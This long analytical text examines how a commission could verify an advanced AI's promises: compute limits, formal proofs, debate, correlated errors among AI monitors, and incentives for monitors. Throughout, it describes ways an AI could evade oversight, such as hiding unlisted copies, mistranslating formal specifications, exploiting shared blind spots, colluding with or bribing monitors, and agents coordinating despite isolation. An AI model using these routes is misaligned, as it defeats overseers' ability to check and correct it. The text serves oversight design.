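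An engineer can check a cable's capacity without understanding what passes through it. The rule limiting that capacity does not cover copies the AI made before anyone installed the cable, or a copy that somebody carries out on a disk. The AI could also use the 1,700 words a second that the cable allows to teach people outside how to build something similar.

Some of these tools could be misused. Whoever controls a chip that blocks undeclared work can also use it to stop other people's work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement. If the AI offered to design such a chip for every developer, the commission should count that as a gain in the AI's power rather than a concession.

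### The same computing power is worth more each year

Computing power is a rough measure of what an AI can do, and the relationship changes over time. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If h is the halving time, then after t months a fixed limit of C operations is worth as much as

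C × 2^(t/h)

operations were worth at the start. The table gives the multiplier.

| Halving time | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 6 | 20 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 23 | 181 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 147 | 4,096 |

At the middle rate, a data centre that stayed at 15 megawatts for three years would end up doing work that would have taken about 340 megawatts at the start, but its meter would show no change.

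These figures come from a period when people did the research, and nobody knows the rate for an AI more capable than any researcher. The AI might also keep an improvement to itself. Outsiders would then know exactly how many operations it was using but have little idea what it could do with them, so they would again depend on the AI's own account, as they did before the meter.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues try to close this gap by restricting research as well. Their draft would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and they compare this with existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. Those restrictions rely partly on human researchers needing laboratories and colleagues. An AI could work out a better algorithm during its permitted tasks and test it on a few chips. A ban on research would then be nearly as hard to check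 as the ban on undisclosed plans.

A limit that falls every year is easier to enforce. The commission would choose a halving time in advance and cut the limit on schedule, raising it again only on evidence that people had gathered themselves. At the middle rate, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁵ operations to about 4.4 × 10²³ over three years to keep the AI's effective capacity constant. If the commission cautiously assumed a halving time of five months but the true figure was 14, an honest AI would have about 4 per cent of its original effective capacity after three years, and might reasonably refuse such terms. A meter cannot measure the true rate, but the commission can choose whether to risk setting the limit too high or too low.

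### Answers that carry their own proof

Some answers, like a completed sudoku, are easy to check no matter who found them. The same is true of formal proofs, which can cover a very wide range of mathematical claims. A formal proof is a list of steps in a precise language, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by a rule on a fixed list. A program called a proof checker compares every step with the rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Checking the steps doesn't require understanding why the theorem is true, so the checker's core can be small enough for a person to read, even when it checks the work of a far more capable system.

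Mathematicians and AI companies often use Lean, a language with a checker of this kind. Lean lets authors add their own assumptions and use the keyword "sorry" to leave gaps in a proof, so the person running the checker has to make sure the proof contains neither. People have occasionally found bugs in the cores of proof checkers, and an AI might find one before people do. Running several checkers written by different teams would reduce that risk.

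A large recent release by OpenAI shows what happens with and without such checks. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced on 6 October 2026 that the company was releasing a broad range of new results from an internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems and that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

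Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results that Lean had not checked. Reports differ on who found the wrong sign. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, which also led it to correct 14 other papers. A commission would care about this difference because outsiders have to rely on the company to tell them about errors that only its own audit can find.

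Where no formal proof exists, people have to read the argument, and they cannot always understand it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The commission would be in a worse position to understand a report on the AI's conduct than specialists are to understand such a paper.

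A formal proof helps only if the formal statement means what people think it means. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example of how a formal version can differ from the original. They wrote a bad proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, using the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). They then asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

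Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a far more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a written paper and Lean code. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen says he thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

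This mismatch would matter less to a commission than to mathematicians, who want to learn from the argument. A commission needs only to know that the final statement is true, and Lean can establish that even if the accompanying explanation is wrong. The danger for a commission lies in the statement itself. Suppose the drafters want a proof that a control program keeps the AI's total computing below a limit L. If uᵢ is the amount that the program lets chip i use, they want

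u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≤ L.

Now suppose the AI translates their request as "uᵢ ≤ L for every chip i". The two versions sound alike in English, and Lean would accept a correct proof of either. With 10,000 chips, the AI's version would allow 10,000 times as much computing.

No program can be relied on to catch every such mistake. Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation from ordinary language is in general harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can solve in all cases. Their result covers every possible text, however, and people can still carefully check a particular short statement. Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of open problems in Lean. According to Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, its maintainers rely on careful human review to catch wrong statements and plan to get occasional help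 from AlphaProof, an AI that searches for proofs. *Unit* (2026), a paper on a new proof checker, recommends giving each notion in the informal text one formal definition under the same name. This makes the two versions easier to compare but does not show whether they match.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI release in which ten results took up 249 pages. Someone who only wants to know whether the results are true can read much less, just the formal statements and the definitions used in them, and leave the rest to the checker. A commission should write those statements itself, or have people it trusts write them, before the AI starts looking for a proof.

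The commission should also decide in advance which statements it needs proved. OpenAI's model produced its 372 groups of results from roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In mathematics, proving a tenth of the problems is a success. But an AI that offered the commission proofs of a hundred safety properties might have left out the one that mattered because it was false. The commission must also be able to run the checker itself. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that outsiders could not yet tell how seriously to take the claim.

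### Proof by questioning

Some claims have no known short written proof, but a verifier can still test them by asking questions. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. For example, an AI might claim that two diagrams, each with the same number of dots and with lines connecting some of them, are different, meaning that nobody could rearrange the dots of one to get the other. The verifier secretly picks one diagram at random, shuffles its dots and asks the AI which diagram it started from. If the diagrams are different, a sufficiently capable AI can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled version carries no information about which one the verifier picked, so the AI can only guess. The probability of guessing correctly in all of 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

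The verifier in this example needs only a coin and the ability to shuffle. Adi Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, completed a proof that a fast verifier can use such methods to check the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. Random choices that the prover cannot predict protect the verifier, like the inspectors' choice of detector array in the zero-knowledge method for warheads.

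An interactive proof could, in principle, convince a commission with a laptop that a huge computation gave a certain result, or that a certain model produced a certain answer. *Delegating Computation* (Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, 2008) showed how to do this for a large class of computations without requiring an impossible amount of extra work from the prover. For today's largest models, producing such a proof can still take far more computing than the original computation. The method also works only for exact questions, such as whether a program with known code gave the output 7, and "does this system respect our political independence?" is not an exact question. Debate between AI systems uses the same idea of questioning a stronger party, but it relies on a human judge instead of a mathematical guarantee.

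### Proofs about machines in the physical world

Some researchers hoped to apply mathematical proof to the behaviour of AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) describe a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that others can check. The proof shows that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification either always or with some minimum probability.

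This would suit a self-binding regime very well if it worked. People would not need to understand the AI or know its motives, because the proof would cover whatever the AI might try. The AI could even supply the proof itself. But people would still have to agree that the specification forbids the right things, and to know that the world model is accurate. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that a proof is about symbols and cannot establish that they match the world. People have to check that by measurement, and nobody has a model of human biology or society that is anywhere near good enough.

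Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that about 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system did what their specification required. They stated that their proof assumed the hardware worked correctly. Yoongu Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data in neighbouring rows. They caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Even a program with a flawless proof could go wrong on any of those 110, because the proof assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it. An AI trying to get around a proof would look for this kind of gap.

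Supporters of the approach reply that a world model can be cautious without being exact. It can allow for a wide range of behaviour, and a simple backup system can take over if sensors detect something outside that range. This is a good answer for narrow systems, such as a circuit breaker that cuts the power when a meter passes a set figure, because an engineer can write a usable model of the breaker and test the breaker many times. For clause (c), on political influence, the model would have to predict how officials respond to advice. Probably only the AI could write such a model, and people could not independently check its accuracy. The objection is therefore close to decisive for the clauses that people most need help with, but a commission could still ask for proofs about the software in its own meters, switches and cables.

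### When outcome checks fail

An outcome check is useful when people can see a bad result in time to act on it, when they can detect it with an instrument the AI does not control, and when the result is close to what they care about. If one of these conditions fails, the check can falsely reassure people. Some promises also produce no result that people could check.

Some violations, such as a secret training run, may be over before anyone sees them. If the run takes three days and inspectors come on the first of every month, the AI can start on the second and have the finished model weeks before the next visit. Punishing the company afterwards would not make the model disappear. Visits at random times are better, but if they average one a month, the chance of a visit during a given three-day run is only 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent. With an average of one visit a day, it would be 95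 per cent. A device that prevents the violation is better still, such as a breaker that cuts the power once the site has used its monthly allowance. No such device exists for harms that build up slowly, such as officials losing the ability to make decisions without the AI, and by the time the result is plain there may be few people left who could reverse it.

If an AI controls the sensors, the problem is partly the one arms inspectors faced, which was whether they could trust their measuring equipment. With an AI, the problem extends to everything between the instrument and the person reading it. A meter may be accurate while the AI manages the network that carries its readings or writes the software that displays them. An AI could also use resources that no sensor measures, without tampering with any of them. For example, an electricity company's meter will not record power from a gas turbine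 on the site, so someone has to walk around the site and look.

A poor proxy can be measured reliably but has little to do with people's real concern. Baker and colleagues separate verifying a technical rule from showing that the rule achieves its purpose, and they leave the second for other work. The growing value of computing power is one example of the gap between the two, and clause (c) offers worse ones. A limit on the number of meetings between the AI and officials would be easy to check, but the AI could respond by writing more persuasive memos. Before accepting a proxy, the drafters should ask how the AI could keep to the rule and still get what the rule was meant to prevent. A more capable AI will find more ways than they do, so they should prefer limits on things that many plans would need, such as hardware, to limits on one method.

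Clause (c) does allow one better measurement. A commission can withhold the AI's advice at random to find out how officials would have decided without it. Suppose that officials decide 800 routine planning applications and receive the AI's advice on a randomly chosen half. If they approve 60 per cent of applications when the AI advises approval and 50 per cent of similar ones without its advice, the advice is changing about one decision in ten. A trial of this size has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference. The commission would still have to decide how much influence is undue, and it could not run such a trial on decisions to go to war, because no parliament holds enough comparable votes. An AI that knew about the trial could also limit its influence on planning applications and exert more on important decisions outside the trial.

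Clause (d), the promise to pursue no undisclosed plans, concerns intentions, and a plan may have no outward result until the AI carries it out. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be as hard for future systems as the general problem of making an AI's aims match people's. People would also have to check that the AI really had this disposition, which they already could not do.

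The drafters can forbid some things a plan would require, such as money the AI controls, machines outside the list, or unrecorded contact with other AI systems. People can check compliance with at least some of these rules, and together the rules might make many plans impractical. They are not equivalent to clause (d), because an AI could obey them all and still be waiting.

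## Using other AI systems as monitors

People who cannot tell what one AI is doing could use another AI to monitor it. The commission in the sample proposal might use one to read the proposer's activity logs, search thousands of hardware leases for signs of a single plan, or recognise an altered copy of the proposer running outside the listed data centres. People would struggle to do any of this alone. But a monitor is useful only if its report gives the commission information that the proposer's own report did not.

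### What makes a second opinion separate

A copy of the proposing AI would share any hidden aim or honest mistake the proposer had, so having the copy monitor compliance and approve would add no evidence. Another AI's judgment counts as separate evidence only if both its origins and its interests differ from the proposer's.

The monitor should come from a different developer, because a single company could instruct or retrain both systems. It should also have learned from different data, and especially not from the proposer's output. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the lists contained nothing about them. The effect disappeared when the two models had started from different base models, so the commission needs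 to know which base model a monitor was built from as well as who sells it. A different training method also helps, since a method can introduce its own errors, such as sounding sure of an answer because human raters like it.

Someone other than the proposer's company should operate the monitor, because an operator can switch it off, filter its inputs or edit its reports. Neither the monitor nor its developer should gain from the proposer's success. A developer that rents computing power from the proposer's company, or hopes to license that company's next model, has a reason to want the monitor to find nothing wrong.

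Even a monitor that met all these conditions would need its own evidence. If the proposer has falsified its activity log, two unrelated monitors that read the same log may both clear the proposer. The commission should give at least one of them data from instruments that the proposer does not control, such as the electricity company's meters.

Sawaf compares self-governance by AI companies to a football team that referees its own match. He proposes an external judging system that monitors the AI as it runs and whose decisions outsiders can inspect. This would help settle who controls the monitor and what it can see. It would not stop the monitor from making the same mistakes as the AI it watches, or as the other monitors.

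### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose two monitors search for the unlisted copies that clause (b) forbids, and each misses 10 per cent of them. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, and m is the share that each monitor misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each monitor misses 10 per cent of copies (m = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), the probability that both miss the same copy is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 per cent. Once one monitor has missed a copy, the other will miss it 55 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if their misses were independent.

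A second monitor's all-clear is less informative when the monitors' errors are correlated. Suppose the commission thinks there is an even chance that an unlisted copy exists, and the monitors never raise a false alarm. An all-clear from one monitor lowers the probability to 9 per cent. A second all-clear lowers it to 1 per cent if the monitors' errors are independent, but only to 5 per cent if the correlation between them is 0.5.

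Hiring more monitors soon stops helping. Statisticians estimate how many independent judges a panel of n judges is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten monitors with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation would never raise that figure above 2. The formula describes how much information the votes contain on average, but it does not predict how often the majority will be right.

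### How alike models' mistakes are

Current models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In the 71-model set, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer, and more than 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher.

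One pair in that set shows why choosing monitors from different companies may not prevent shared errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between models, correcting for the fact that accurate models often agree just because they are both right. Two models whose errors are independent and that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. The measure divides the agreement above chance by the most that could occur above chance. It also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by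 accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Harder questions did not seem to explain much of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent to 41). A monitor that resembles the proposer might therefore judge it too generously as well as overlook the same things.

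Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors affect a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent predicted for independent votes. The whole panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8. Some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Even so, Kohli found that human annotators' votes were more independent than the models' votes.

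Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three competing companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The table shows the average correlations in both studies, and its last column applies them to the two monitors searching for unlisted copies.

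| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Worth how many independent judges | Violations both of two monitors would miss if each missed 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 4.5 per cent |
| Five smaller open-weight models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 2.9 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 6.0 per cent |
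| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 | 2.7 per cent |

Nobody knows whether these correlations would hold for hunting hidden copies, which is very different from judging sentences. The last column is probably optimistic, because an average over pairs understates how often every model fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 480 questions. All 15 were wrong on the same 16 questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicted from their average correlation of 0.46. The statistical model needed a correlation of 0.88 to reproduce that result. Using only one model from each company did not remove the gap.

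The averages also hold only if the proposer breaks its rules in a typical way. Suppose all the monitors overlook the same 3 per cent of possible hiding places. They would catch a careless violator 97 per cent of the time, but a proposer that knew about the blind spot would use it every time, and the detection probability d would be zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring shared errors on the outputs that the system under evaluation could actually produce, instead of inferring independence from the names of models or companies. It also points out that an error shared by every judge causes no disagreement that would reveal it.

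A monitor from a different model family may still make the same errors as the AI it checks. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen judge had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judging system. The researchers could not tell whether the shared errors came from similar training, overly literal reading, a reluctance to give top marks, or unstated conventions among the human markers.

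A difference in capability seems to help more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and smaller open-weight ones. Suppose the commission pairs a strong monitor that misses 10 per cent of violations with a weak one that misses 30 per cent. At a correlation of 0.07, both would miss about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for two strong monitors with a correlation of 0.56. The weak monitor would probably raise more false alarms for the commission to investigate. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the majority verdict of the three strong judges was also more accurate than the mixed panel's, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5. The mixed pair therefore makes sense only if a flag from either monitor is enough to start an inspection.

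The commission can measure this before it chooses a monitor, by planting violations and recording which ones each candidate misses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a suitable measure. It runs each model five times on every question, pairs one model's runs with another's, and calculates how often both gave the same wrong answer among pairs where at least one was wrong. Pairs where both models were right don't count, so easy questions can't hide a shared weakness.

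### Monitors weaker than the AI they watch

A dominant proposer has no equal, so every available monitor may be weaker than the system it has to watch. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems that can do more than their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly supervision fails as the capability gap grows in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They expressed capability as an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven.

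Engels and colleagues had models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer. In Debate, a judge hears from both sides and has to choose the right answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI at an imaginary company tries to escape while a monitor tries to prevent it. The researchers used the results to estimate how the chance of successful oversight depends on the two sides' general capability. When the supervised AI was 400 points ahead, they estimated that chance at 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 in Backdoor Code, 9.4 in Wargames and 51.7 in Debate, where a judge who tossed a coin would score 50. The success rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

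These estimates already include help from intermediate monitors. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks one stronger still. This can work better than having the weak model check the strongest one directly, but the whole chain fails if any link does. If each of three links works 80 per cent of the time, the chain works only 51 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues found that adding links did not help where the deceiver had the advantage even against an equally capable monitor.

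The percentages deserve little trust because the games are simple, the models were acting out deception on request, and the capability ratings came from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. More capable models did better at Backdoor Code because more of their hidden flaws worked, not because inspectors found the working ones harder to notice, which is more encouraging than the totals.

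Together with the studies of shared errors, however, this finding makes it hard for the commission to choose a monitor. A monitor close to the proposer's level is more likely to share its mistakes, while one far below it is more likely to lose to it. A mixed panel reduces both risks somewhat. Monitors also do better with narrow jobs where the proposer's extra ability gives it little advantage. For example, a fairly simple program can compare two sets of electricity readings, however clever the AI that produced one of them.

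### Rival experts and debate

A monitor does not need to be neutral. Courts hear from opposing lawyers because each has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts studied when this works in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, the parties can withhold evidence, but the decision-maker can verify whatever they show.

A commission can sometimes learn the truth from a single interested party. Suppose that the proposer's records would prove how many unlisted copies it runs, and that it can hide the records but not forge them. If it stays silent, a shrewd commission will assume the largest possible number. Any proposer with fewer copies would therefore do better to show its records. This works only if the commission knows that the records exist and what the proposer would like to hide. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between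 interested parties does not generally make up for a lack of such knowledge. It can do so when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one will then want to reveal whatever the other conceals.

A rival's scrutiny gives a weaker judge real help against a stronger expert, and the commission should encourage rival developers to search for violations. But this helps only when the rival can produce evidence and the commission can verify it. A rival cannot produce a record of the proposer's plans if only the proposer knows them. If the commission cannot verify a technical claim even after seeing the evidence, both sides can lie, and it will hear two fluent but contradictory accounts. Two AI companies may also agree on the point that the commission needs them to dispute. For example, both might gain if the commission believed that surprise inspections were unnecessary.

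*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes extending this competition to questions that the judge cannot answer. Two AI systems defend opposite answers. Each attacks the weakest step in the other's case, which the other then breaks into smaller claims, until the dispute comes down to something a person can check. Training rewards whichever system persuades the judge. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

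Debate has worked in experiments where the judge lacked information. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges about stories only the debaters could read. After a debate, human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly and weaker AI judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent without one. The judges could tell which quotations came from the story, so the debaters could not fool them with invented ones. They could also have understood the story if they had read it, whereas a commission judging an advanced AI might not understand the relevant evidence even with full access to it. Engels and colleagues found that on one set of questions, more capable debaters misled judges no more often, while more capable judges did better. On another set, the capability of debaters or judges made little difference.

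Long arguments expose a deeper weakness, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the proposer defends a suspicious pattern of network traffic with an argument of 1,000 steps. One step is wrong, but neither side knows which, though the opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false. If the opponent challenges a step at random, it has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the error. The judge cannot reject every argument of this kind, because a sound argument of 1,000 steps would survive the challenge too.

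Small doubts add up. If each of 1,000 independent steps is 99.9 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 per cent, yet a judge who looked at any single step would find almost nothing to object to.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed two repairs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) showed that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent that does vastly more, if the right answer follows from a reasonably short series of steps that people could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) removes the need for the opponent to find the wrong step. One AI breaks its claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. To win, the first AI has to show where those estimates are wrong, so it gains nothing from an argument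 that confuses both of them.

That second proof assumes that small changes in the estimates do not greatly change the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument violates this assumption. If each step is 99.99 per cent likely instead of 99.9, the probability of the whole argument rises from 37 to 90 per cent. The commission could refuse to rely on such sensitive arguments, but it would then reject some true ones. It also needs the debaters to be real opponents, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

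### Monitors that make a deal

Economists have studied the same risk among people. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) describes an owner who hires a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor may find proof that the worker did less than he claimed, which he can hide but not forge. The worker would pay him to hide it, up to the amount the worker would lose if it were reported. To prevent this bribe, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least that much for reporting the proof.

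Heavier penalties therefore make honest supervision more expensive. If the proposer's company would lose $1 billion when a monitor found an unlisted copy, it could offer the monitor's developer almost that much to overlook it. An AI could have far more at stake, and it might offer computing power, access to other systems or a share of later influence, none of which would show up in a bank account. If the AI expected to gain permanent control, the commission could not outbid it.

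Even without a bribe, a monitor may not bother to look. In his working paper *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) gives the example of a restaurant owner who pays an employee to check the till. If she pays a bonus for reporting a shortage, he will report one without counting. If she pays the same wage whatever he says, he still has no reason to count. She can solve this by secretly removing some money on some nights. She pays him on those nights only if he reports a shortage, and on other nights only if he does not.

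The commission could do this with planted violations. Suppose it plants violations in 10 per cent of cases, and pays $10 for reporting a planted violation and $1.11 for clearing a case that has none. A monitor that clears every case or flags every case without looking earns an average of $1 per case. A monitor that looks earns $2, so looking is worthwhile if it costs less than $1. Airport security does something similar by occasionally showing inspectors an image of a bomb that is not there.

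The scheme breaks down if the monitor learns which violations are planted, and Rahman acknowledges that his contract does not protect against the two sides sharing what they know. In the commission's case, the proposer could easily exploit this because it knows which violations are its own. If it tells the monitor, the monitor can earn $1.11 by keeping quiet about a real violation and nothing by reporting it, since the commission planted nothing there. The proposer would not have to pay the monitor. The commission should therefore pay much more for a confirmed real violation than for a planted one. It also has to make its planted violations look like the work of an AI more capable than the people designing them.

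Adding a monitor to watch the first one does not solve this. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain in which each monitor can accuse the one before it. Neighbours can make private deals, investigations sometimes fail, and nobody values honesty for its own sake. The reward for an accusation has to be large enough to beat a bribe. But a large reward also tempts a monitor to make false accusations unless the next monitor investigates honestly, and that monitor needs a still larger reward. Suppose half of all investigations succeed and each costs a tenth of the largest reward anyone can pay. The reward then has to grow by at least 5 per cent at every level, so it passes that limit within about 45 levels. A monitor at the limit has no reason to be honest, so the monitor before it does not face an honest investigation and has no reason to be honest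 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier monitor, back to the first.

Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically without being rewarded for it. A monitoring AI that reliably told the truth would serve the same purpose, but confirming that it did would raise the same difficulty people already have with the proposer. Strulovici's result assumes that every investigation can fail, so the commission can avoid the problem by requiring accusations that people can settle by checking for themselves. For example, if a monitor gives the address of a building where it says an unlisted copy is held, inspectors can go there without having to investigate the monitor's motives.

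The proposer might threaten its monitors instead of bribing them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analyse a monitor who knows about wrongdoing but fears retaliation. If an inspection follows every complaint and never happens otherwise, the wrongdoer can tell who complained. The commission can protect its monitors by carrying out some inspections at random, without a complaint. These would also catch violations that every monitor has missed.

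In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents in one evaluation had communicated with each other and acted together, although the test should have kept them apart. The agents all came from the same developer, so this is much better evidence about copies of one system than about monitors from rival companies. It is a reason to distrust a design in which several copies check one another, and it shows that the commission cannot assume its monitors are separated just because its instructions require it. The commission could keep monitors on separate networks, conceal which monitor will review which records, and rotate them by lot. Even then, two similar models could spare the proposer for the same reason without communicating.

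### Who appoints, pays and admits the monitor

Human auditors have a simpler conflict of interest when the company they check also employs them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

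The commission could copy most of that arrangement by choosing the monitors, charging every developer a fee that does not depend on the findings, and repeating some of the checks. Repeating a check was easy in Gujarat because anyone with the right equipment could measure the smoke again. It would be nearly as easy for the computing limit in clause (a), but nobody has a measurement to repeat for clause (d).

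AI companies' current arrangements leave more control with the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. Such assessments are useful, but if the company writes the claims, the assessors may never ask about what it left out.

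Access limits what even an honest evaluator can find. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the longest continuous access that OpenAI gave an outside tester in the round that included GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. Some testers could use versions without the usual safety filters, which helps show what a model can do, but three weeks is a short time to look for something a model is trying to hide. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots, sending a prompt as a user would. To check clause (b), evaluators would also need to see what the AI does on the company's own machines, and perhaps the results of tools that examine its internals.

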